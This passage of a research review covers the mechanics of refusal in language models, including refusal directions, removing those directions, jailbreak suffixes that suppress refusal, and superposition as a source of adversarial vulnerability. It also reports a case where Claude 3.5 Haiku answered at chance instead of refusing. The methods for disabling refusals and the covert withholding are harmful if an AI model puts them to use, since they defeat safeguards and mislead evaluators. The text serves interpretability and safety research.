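Ball and colleagues also tested for causation. When they reworded prompts so that they lay further along the refusal direction, suffixes succeeded less often, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Rewarding the suffix search for producing a larger push raised average success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, and the strongest rewards reduced it to about 1%. The push probably contributes to success, but these effects are much smaller than the observational correlations might suggest.

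### Where zero is

Removing a direction sets an activation's extent along it to zero, which assumes that zero means "no refusal". In the toy model, harmless prompts have an average extent of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so removal pushes a harmful prompt past that average to 0.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, proposed a correction. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here fixes the zero point. If m is the harmless average, their edit is

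x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + (r̂ · m) r̂ + αr.

Setting α to 0 gives x the average extent of the harmless prompts along the direction, and setting it to 1 gives x that of the harmful prompts. For the harmful prompt at (5, 5) with α = 0, the result is (0.8, −0.6) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2, 1), which is the harmless average.

Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models, using Llama 3 70B to judge whether each reply was a refusal. With simple addition, the result depended on how far the prompt already extended along the direction. The corrected edit made harmful and harmless prompts behave more alike at the same α, though not identically. The correction mattered most in a recurrent, non-transformer model, which produced random characters after plain removal but coherent text after the corrected edit.

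This account differs from the 2024 experiments on how to remove a direction, but not on whether one direction can control refusal. It also shows why tests of necessity need a check on text quality, since an edit that breaks the model also stops refusals.

### Many directions, perhaps one decision

A more serious challenge came from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradients, rather than averaged activations, to search for directions that would cause refusal when added and, when removed, stop refusal without changing replies to harmless requests. The directions they found reduced TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less, on average, than the difference of means did.

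They then looked for sets of directions at right angles to one another, such that any mixture of them with no negative weights would also control refusal. They call the set of all such mixtures a concept cone. In two dimensions, for example, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To measure how well a cone worked, they sampled 256 directions from it. The weakest samples became worse at controlling refusal as cones gained dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

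This seems to contradict the idea of a single direction, but the toy model has a cone as well:

| Direction | Harmful prompt (5, 5) after removal | Harmless prompt (2, 1) after adding 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 5), sum 5, answers | (7, 1), sum 8, refuses |
| (0, 1) | (5, 0), sum 5, answers | (2, 6), sum 8, refuses |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6), sum 0.2, answers | (5, 5), sum 10, refuses |

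Every direction in that quarter of the plane passes both tests, although the toy model has only one rule for refusing. So a whole cone of directions can control refusal even when a model has only one mechanism for it.

Wollschläger and colleagues found further evidence for separate mechanisms. They found a refusal direction at a right angle to the difference of means, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers, which showed that a right angle isn't enough to make two directions independent. They introduced a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the other as strong as before in the activations at every layer. Several directions came close to this standard and still controlled refusal, though each additional one was less effective. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together stopped more refusals than removing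 the difference of means.

The team also tested whether text could affect one of these directions without any edits to activations. They added a term to GCG that rewarded suppressing the direction. The resulting suffixes worked 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. A more cautious interpretation is that refusal has several independent inputs. In the toy model, removing (1, 0) leaves the extent along (0, 1) unchanged, and removing both does more than removing either, yet both contribute to the same sum. The experiments don't rule out that real models similarly combine separate inputs into a single decision. The researchers also optimised all their directions towards the same example replies, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

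*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examined how many dimensions are needed to control refusal reliably. It used three standard methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. A single direction controlled refusals of harmful requests almost as well as several did. All three methods found an effective direction for Qwen, and two did for Llama. The directions differed but gave comparable control, as they would if each fed into a common decision.

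### Refusals that have other causes

The same study found that removing the directions for safety refusals had little effect when the prompt itself told the model to refuse. In one test, the prompt told the model to refuse every request and then asked it to compare nuclear fission with nuclear fusion. The researchers then built separate sets of directions from refusing and affirmative replies to harmless questions, but even five dimensions didn't reliably control these refusals. On Llama, removing them mostly failed to stop the refusals, and on Qwen it also made the text incoherent.

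Wang and colleagues infer that instructed refusals have a richer geometry than safety refusals. Some of the difference may come from their method, since they found the safety directions by comparing two kinds of request and the others by comparing two kinds of reply. Instructed refusal might help explain why Llama-2 kept refusing when its prompt contained safety instructions. However, in the two newer models that Wang and colleagues tested, one direction still controlled refusal when the instruction was to refuse only harmful requests.

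*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of questions too incomplete to answer, requests that treated the model as a person, and requests involving hate speech or crime. Each kind gave a different direction. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at a right angle.

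Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. Joad and colleagues chose 200 test prompts so that the unmodified model refused half the harmful ones and half the harmless ones. On Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates to at least 92%, so the model refused more without becoming better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The wording of the responses differed by direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, and the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

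Removing directions had a different effect. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. On a pooled test covering many kinds of refusal, removing the safety direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. That is hard to reconcile with the first result, even given the different mix of prompts. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 70% to 87%. So despite the paper's title, a single direction came fairly close to controlling all 11 kinds of refusal.

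The researchers explain this by proposing that the kinds of refusal share a core of sparse autoencoder features, with further features for particular topics and styles. Two other papers support the link between directions and wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, most strongly in Llama, and changed the reason they gave. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing one group of features from the late layers of Gemma-2-9B turned first-person refusals into third-person warnings about the request.

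As in activation patching, tests of sufficiency and tests of necessity can give different results without contradicting each other. If several inputs count toward one threshold for refusal, increasing any of them enough will cause a refusal, but removing one will stop only the refusals that depended on it. Tests of sufficiency will therefore tend to make refusal look simpler than tests of necessity do.

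### Recognising harm and acting on it

Arditi and colleagues reported that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction. They noted that an earlier team had found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Some jailbreaks greatly weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal largely intact.

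Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse, so the researchers needed a test to distinguish them. They followed the request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

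The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request. The second is more ambiguous. A reader of the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just promote refusal words, whose meaning depends on context. If so, the direction would favour "No" whether or not the assessment had changed, so the test can't show that the assessment stayed the same.

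The results may also depend on where the researchers read the harmfulness direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed the direction the same way in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the instruction's last token explained how far prompts extended along the direction. The direction may therefore reflect how an instruction ends as well as whether it is harmful. This finding doesn't explain why adding the direction changed the answers in Zhao and colleagues' test, but it weakens conclusions based only on measuring the direction.

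*Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates a recognition direction from an execution direction in three models. To find the recognition direction, the researchers disabled the attention heads most responsible for refusal and trained a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. To find the execution direction, they looked at what those heads added on harmful requests beyond what they added on harmless ones. The two directions were strongly opposed in early layers and close to a right angle in late ones.

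Wu and colleagues then added the recognition direction while the models responded to 100 ambiguous prompts. One prompt asked for an effective way to silence someone, which could mean quieting a noisy neighbour or seriously harming a person.

| Model | Sinister interpretations, before and after | Share of those the model refused, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% → 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 74% | 93% |
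| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% → 96% | 94% |

Llama usually accepted the sinister interpretation and added a warning, so it recognised harm without refusing. Mistral and Qwen nearly always refused, as expected if recognising harm normally leads to refusal. Adding the execution direction to harmless Alpaca requests made Llama refuse 96% of the time, Mistral 42% and Qwen 18%. The paper presents the separation as universal, but the clearest behavioural evidence for it comes from one model, Llama.

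Another of its tests is weaker than it looks. After the researchers disabled the refusal heads, adding any amount of the recognition direction failed to make the models refuse. This is unsurprising, because those heads were the components most responsible for refusing. The right angle between the directions isn't decisive either, since Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other.

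However, other methods also support the idea that models can represent harm without refusing. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families, with the widest gap in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Yin and colleagues found attention heads that stayed active during successful attacks, and Claude's harmful-request features became active while it was still complying with the initials prompt. These findings fit the 2024 results if Arditi and colleagues' direction mostly captures the later step from recognising harm to refusing.

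### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model can also withhold information without appearing to refuse. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported early results from asking Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Claude answered all of them correctly, but when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, it answered 62 correctly (48.1%).

That score is about what guessing would give. A model that always chose the wrong option to mislead the user would have scored close to zero. The multiple-choice format may help explain why Claude chose an option at all. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) links forced letter answers to weaker refusal in open models.

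The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that the statement of intent changed which option Claude represented as correct. A feature that normally responds to correct answers was weaker than before, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The second was that Claude selected the right option and a later step reversed the choice. This didn't fit the evidence either, because the attention heads that normally carry the correct answer forward were often attending to the wrong option.

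The evidence favoured the third explanation, interference with those heads. A feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which is also active when Claude turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative, interacted with features that detect harmful phrases. This lowered the heads' attention scores, so the two options had similar scores and the wrong one was often slightly ahead. At one such head, the effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature did not interact significantly with the correct-answer features.

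Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only some of the middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, which is strong evidence that the interference happens there. The information needed for the right answer was therefore still present in nearly every case, despite the drop in accuracy. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could likewise mean that a model is withholding answers.

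The proposed mechanism disrupts how the model selects an answer. It doesn't require the model to work out which option would mislead the user, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude planned to deceive anyone.

Harm detection was harder to control than refusal. Steering against the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. This may be because Claude builds up its assessment of harm over many layers before that assessment reaches the refusal feature. The researchers also found interactions involving parts of the activations that their features didn't capture.

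The base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. So later training must have either created the behaviour or extended an existing mechanism to these questions, and the researchers don't yet know which.

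## Do attacks exploit real features or accidents of the network?

Studying a model through its jailbreaks makes sense only if an attack uses some of the mechanisms that process ordinary text. If it does, a successful attack is evidence about what the model has learned, and an explanation of it may apply to other prompts and models. But an attack could also depend on an accident, such as the way one training run happened to arrange the model's weights. Explaining it might then reveal little beyond why that attack worked. Researchers were asking this question before jailbreaks, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and toy networks small enough to analyse exactly.

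### Patterns that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that attacks on image classifiers exploit real patterns in the data. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for getting labels right, so the classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, which is a broader idea than a direction in activation space. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

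average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0.

Suppose ear shape measures +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a faint texture measures +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats. Both predict the label perfectly. An attacker who can shift either measurement by 0.2 can only lower a dog's ear shape to +0.8, which still indicates a dog, but can lower its texture to −0.1, which indicates a cat. Ilyas and colleagues call features like this texture non-robust.

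To test whether attacks use real features, the team took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, and picked a new class for each at random. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged, so the new labels seemed wrong. Yet a second network trained on these relabelled pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. The alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of real photographs, since the second network would have learned nothing useful from accidents of the first.

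In another experiment the team tried to remove the fragile patterns. They began with a network that had gone through adversarial training, meaning it was trained on attacks against itself. For each photograph, they took an unrelated picture and optimised its pixels until its late-layer activations nearly matched the photograph's. This is close to feature visualization, with a whole set of activations as the target. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was accurate both with and without attacks. When the pictures were built from a standard network instead, the new network had good accuracy but almost no robustness. The results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the fragility seems to come at least partly from the data.

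Ilyas and colleagues point out that interpretability methods designed to favour patterns people recognise may hide patterns the network relies on.

They don't claim that every attack exploits useful features. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that exploit none, and from which a new network learns nothing general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the 2019 experiments measured usefulness only in supervised classification. It proposes calling a feature truly useful only if it supports good representations under several kinds of learning. That standard is reasonable for a general theory of vision, but it matters less for finding out what one classifier uses, since a classifier can rely on a pattern that isn't useful for anything else.

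### How overlap lets an attacker in

The rival account starts inside the network, with superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. In a network with a dimension for every feature, the rebuilt value of the first feature depends on the original features with weights

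(1, 0, 0, 0, …).

With superposition, the weights look more like

(1, ε, −ε, ε, …),

where the small number ε is interference, a side effect of sharing dimensions. It does little harm on ordinary inputs, because only a few features are active at once. An attacker, however, can nudge all the other features together, each in whichever direction helps. The small effects add up, much as small pixel changes do in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of image attacks.

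Take a network that has to decide which of four classes has the most evidence, but has only two dimensions for storing them. It gives the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). An input with evidence of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 produces the activation

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4).

The network scores each class by how far the activation extends along that class's direction. The scores are 0.6, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.4, so the network correctly answers class 1. An attacker adds 0.25 of evidence for class 3. The activation moves to (0.35, 0.4) and the network answers class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. The directions for classes 1 and 3 are opposite, so adding to one subtracts from the other. With four dimensions, one per class, the scores would be 0.6, 0.4, 0.25 and 0, and the answer wouldn't change.

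A cleverer attacker would spread the change over all four classes. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proved which change works best in a linear network of this kind. To turn class 1 into class 2, the evidence for each class i should change in proportion to

wᵢ · (w₂ − w₁),

where wᵢ is the direction for class i. Here w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1), and the four products are −1, 1, 1 and −1. Changing the evidence by 0.06 in each of these directions is enough:

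| Change in evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Size of change | Activation in two dimensions | Answer with two dimensions | Answer with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.6, 0.4) | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| 0, 0, +0.25, 0 | 0.25 | (0.35, 0.4) | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| −0.06, +0.06, +0.06, −0.06 | 0.12 | (0.48, 0.52) | Class 2 | Class 1 |

Class 1 has the most evidence in every row. The spread-out attack is less than half the size of the single change, and half of it concerns classes that are neither the right answer nor the wrong one.

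On this account, an attack is partly meaningful and partly accidental. The four classes are real, but class 3 is connected to class 2 only because of how the network stored them. The attack can still reveal which classes share a dimension, but someone who took it at face value would wrongly conclude that evidence for class 3 is evidence for class 2.

### Changing superposition in toy networks

Researchers can control how much superposition a toy network has by changing how often each feature appears in the training data. The rarer the features, the more of them the network packs into the same space. Elhage and colleagues varied this frequency and attacked the resulting networks with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The team was hesitant to say how far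 superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there were other good explanations.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions and attacked them using gradients. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. To test whether making networks robust also reduces superposition, they trained networks on an even mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the one pair they compared closely, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

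Two of Gorton and Lewis's results show that the amount of superposition doesn't fully explain a network's vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and the robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the importance of the arrangement with a larger version of the four-class task. Because they could recompute the right answer after each attack, they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the right answer didn't. They found attacks with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within a limit, and compared each one with the best attack predicted by the formula:

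| Classes | Dimensions | Cosine similarity to the predicted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

Random directions scored about zero. The close match between the attacks and the predicted direction is not very surprising. In a linear network, the gradient of the gap between two class scores is exactly that direction, so a search that follows gradients should end up near it. The result confirms that the formula describes these attacks, but it is weak evidence about more complicated networks.

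Removing superposition is a more informative test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any of the sizes tested. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes steadily reduced accuracy under attack. The team also forced one class's direction to stay at a right angle to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, though the team acknowledges that they don't show vulnerability always requires it.

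### Why attacks transfer

Attacks made for one image classifier often work on another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks learning the same fragile patterns from similar data. Another possible explanation, based on superposition, is that the networks store their features in similar arrangements.

In the four-class example, turning all four directions by the same angle leaves the dot products between them unchanged, so the best attack on the original network is also the best attack on the rotated one. But suppose another network stores class 3 opposite class 2 rather than opposite class 1. Adding 0.25 of evidence for class 3, which fooled the first network, now moves the activation to (0.6, 0.15), and class 1, the right answer, wins by more than it did before the attack.

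How similarly two networks arrange their features depends on the data. Networks tend to arrange features that often appear together so that they interfere little with each other. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on data with three patterns of correlation, and tested 45 pairs of networks for each pattern. When features appeared independently, networks arranged them in many different ways, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features appeared in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks converged on nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

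These percentages come from the toy task, and they varied widely for linked pairs (a standard deviation of 18 points). Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting points did arrange their classes consistently. The pattern of overlap between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 between networks, and similar classes such as cats and dogs lay close together. This fits the explanation, but the networks had the same architecture and training data. Transfer between very different networks is harder to explain, and these correlations don't show how often attacks would transfer.

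### From toy networks to photographs

An image classifier has many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the class directions, so the formula might not apply. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on four sets of photographs and narrowed the last layer before the class scores, which forced the classes to overlap. For each successful attack, they compared the predicted and measured effects of the altered pixels on every class except the original and the target, where the attack's aim guarantees a match. In one attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", the altered pixels also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse", as predicted from the overlap.

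| Dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes | Correlation between predicted and measured effects | Accuracy without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

Overlap predicted the attacks best in the least accurate networks. Experiments with another architecture, ResNet-50, suggest that lower accuracy doesn't explain the growing overlap, because overlap also grew there while accuracy was more stable. But attacks also succeeded on networks with ten dimensions for ten classes, where overlap in the last layer predicted very little about them. Some other weakness must have been responsible, perhaps superposition in earlier layers, which the experiments didn't measure.

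The team also trained classifiers with increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, instead of narrowing the last layer. As the penalty grew, the number of independent directions along which the activations varied fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 at the weakest penalty tested to 0.79. A common training technique can therefore create the same kind of overlap.

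The superposition account can also explain Ilyas and colleagues' most striking result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network trained on the altered, mislabelled pictures learned to classify real photographs because the alterations encoded overlapping combinations of useful features. If they are right, the 2019 experiment is consistent with both accounts. Ilyas and colleagues still attribute a pattern's fragility to the relationship between the data and the permitted changes, whereas Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network stores the pattern. On the latter view, the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at a right angle to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one that doesn't.

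### Why robust training reduces superposition, when it does

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the accounts into one causal chain. On this view, adversarial training makes a network stop using its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition.

Elimadi first repeated Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment and found that robust networks dropped more features than standard ones. Elimadi then fixed in advance which of 100 features counted as robust, multiplying the values of 30 by 6 (robust) and those of the other 70 by 0.2 (non-robust). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 in all four conditions, while the standard network dropped none in two of them.

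The match is perfect, but the experiment's design made it likely. When each feature was active a fifth of the time, the attacker could change an input by a total of about 1.3, while an active weak feature had a value of only about 0.18. An attack could easily overwhelm such a feature, and dropping it did little harm to the network's performance. The network was also trained to rebuild its input, so there were no labels for a feature to help predict. Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features do help a classifier predict labels, so dropping them would make it less accurate. The experiment shows that robust training can discard weak features and thereby reduce superposition, but it doesn't show that the discarded features are the ones that image attacks exploit. Elimadi also chose the range of conditions in which robust networks consistently dropped more features, and describes the weak features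 as an approximation of the 2019 definition of non-robust features.

Evidence from real classifiers is mixed. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the image classifier ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately for the more robust versions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another cause. But the robust networks' activations may instead have varied along fewer independent directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much.

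Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They measured each sparse autoencoder feature's share p of the total activity, and computed an effective number of features

F = exp(−Σ p ln p).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

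In small image classifiers, adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features when there were two classes, and reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost up to half its features in early layers and gained up to four times as many in deep ones. Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it has to reduce the number it uses.

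This might reconcile the two ResNet-18 results. Gorton and Lewis's versions had learned ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes, so they would have had less spare capacity. But the teams also used different measures, both of which depend on how well the autoencoders work. Bereska and colleagues' results still rule out the claim that a network always becomes robust by reducing superposition. They are compatible with a weaker claim, that robust networks arrange their features so that overlap does less damage, because a count of features doesn't measure how they interfere.

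### Do garbled prompts use the same pathways as ordinary text?

None of these robustness experiments used a language model, and the ones that made attacks disappear by removing superposition used only toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues point out that language models do meet the main condition for superposition, which is having more features to represent than dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. But an adversarial suffix isn't a tiny change to an input, so the definition of a non-robust feature doesn't carry over directly, and no one has shown that suffixes work because features overlap.

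Researchers studying language models have mostly asked a different question, whether a model processes optimised prompts with the same parts it uses for natural text. The evidence suggests that it partly does. Optimised prompts produce unusual activations through much of the model, but they seem to depend on some of the same internal dimensions as natural text and can end in similar states.

*Between the Bars* (2024) describes jailbreaks found with gradients as bugs that induce features. Their activations were far from those of normal text, even prompts with very similar meaning, so a clustering program could separate the jailbreaks without labels. Yet the attacks had some structure. They were similar in meaning to the outputs they produced, and the researchers understood the changes they caused in the model well enough to reproduce them by steering. Steering could make a model more or less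 susceptible to jailbreaks, or make it comply without one. This fits the evidence on the refusal direction, which ordinary requests affect but an odd suffix can also suppress.

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) provides evidence that human and optimised prompts use separate pathways. It compared prompts written by people with prompts optimised by AutoPrompt, using factual questions and two small models from 2022. One optimised prompt for naming the continent a place belongs to was "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". On the larger model, the optimised prompts were right 46% of the time, against 29% for the human ones. The paper also measured how far two prompts activated the same MLP neurons, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same type scored 33 to 66, while prompts of different types scored 13 to 26. Two human prompts that activated similar neurons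 also tended to give the same answers, but this relationship was almost absent between human and optimised prompts.

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models developed a distinct pathway for unnatural text by chance. But the human prompts were paraphrases of one another and so shared many words, while the optimised prompts contained quite different tokens. Different words should activate different neurons even if the model handles them in the same way. The prompt types also activated somewhat more of the same neurons in the larger of the two models, so the gap might shrink as models get larger.

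*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) showed that GCG can replace a natural prompt with an unreadable "twin" that makes a model behave similarly, and that these twins can also work on other models. The search samples several continuations of the natural prompt, then looks for a garbled prompt that makes the same continuations about as likely. One twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat".

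In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) made such pairs for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the two models whose training text they could examine, the twins used rarer tokens than the originals. The researchers suggest that models may have learned these tokens poorly, which could make the search more likely to pick them. In both kinds of prompt, removing the final punctuation mark often changed the output more than removing any other token, and nouns also mattered.

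A simple classifier could tell the twins from the originals using the activations of only a few neurons. To find out whether the twins depended on these neurons, Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive ones to zero and measured how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. This disrupted the output more than zeroing random neurons did, but in most layers the effect was about as large for natural prompts as for the twins. The neurons therefore don't seem to form a special pathway for garbled text, though in some models the effect was stronger in the first and last layers.

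The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into next-token predictions. In the chat models, the predictions for the twins and the originals were similar in early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and converged sharply in the last few. The final agreement is expected, because the search selected twins for producing similar outputs, but the experiment shows how late it comes. A model can apparently process two prompts quite differently for most of its depth and still reach nearly the same prediction.

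Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case that garbled text can carry meaning. They started with a natural passage, shuffled its words and inserted stray symbols. A search based on GCG then altered the string until two models could translate it back. Five other models, which had played no part in the search, answered questions about the passages:

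| Passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised | 80% | 54% |

Because the facts were invented, the models could not have answered from memory. The optimised strings did much better than the shuffled ones, so the search clearly added something that models other than the two it used could interpret. The team also fine-tuned models on garbled versions of 1,000 instructions, paired with normal answers. In head-to-head comparisons judged by another model, these models did about as well as models trained on the natural instructions.

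Duan and colleagues tested how a model processes such a string by removing one token at a time and measuring the change in the model's final activation. Removing words from the original passage generally changed the activation more than removing the surrounding noise. Activations for the garbled and natural versions also became more similar as the model processed the question that followed, which the team interprets as the model recovering the right word order. This second result is weaker evidence because both versions ended with the same question, which alone would make the activations more similar.

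The strings still contained many of the original words, and the method worked much less well when the researchers excluded those words. So these experiments show that a model can pick a message out of noise, probably with much of the processing it uses for normal text. But a jailbreak suffix comes from a search for a compliant reply rather than a translation, so it may contain no message.

Suffixes optimised on different models activate some of the same features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the sparse autoencoder features that suffixes activated most strongly, dividing the number of features two strings share by the number that either one activates. These suffixes scored 0.36 on average against each other and 0.09 against random text. For two lists of 50 features, that means sharing about 26 features and about 8, respectively. The paper concludes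 that the search converges on a shared set of features. Some of the overlap could instead reflect the odd punctuation and word fragments typical of these strings. Comparing the suffixes with equally odd but harmless prompts would help to separate the two explanations.

Even if garbled suffixes share a mechanism, other jailbreaks may not use it. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* examined 10,800 jailbreak attempts by 35 methods and trained probes on the prompts' activations to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained on but did poorly on new ones, and the paper concludes that different methods work through different features.

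## Have attacks found flaws that other methods missed?

If attacks exploit what a model has learned, they should help people find mistakes they didn't know about. So a practical test of any method for studying a model is whether it leads someone to an unknown flaw that they can then confirm, or to a flaw that someone else has planted. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, and several co-authors have argued for judging interpretability by useful tasks like these, because plausible explanations are easy to produce, while a predicted mistake can be checked. This standard is demanding and may undervalue basic research whose uses come later, but it lets researchers compare attacks directly with other tools.

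### Reading a mistake off an optimised image

Most attacks on image classifiers teach people little, because the changes look like noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, therefore optimised the activations of an image generator, a network that draws realistic pictures, instead of optimising pixels. The generator drew a patch covering a sixteenth of the image. The program pasted it into many photographs, at random positions and with random distortions, and minimised

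(average error in reaching the chosen wrong class) + λ · (roughness of the patch).

A patch that works in many settings can't depend on the details of one photograph, and the roughness penalty discourages fine-grained noise. The patches tend to contain shapes that people can describe.

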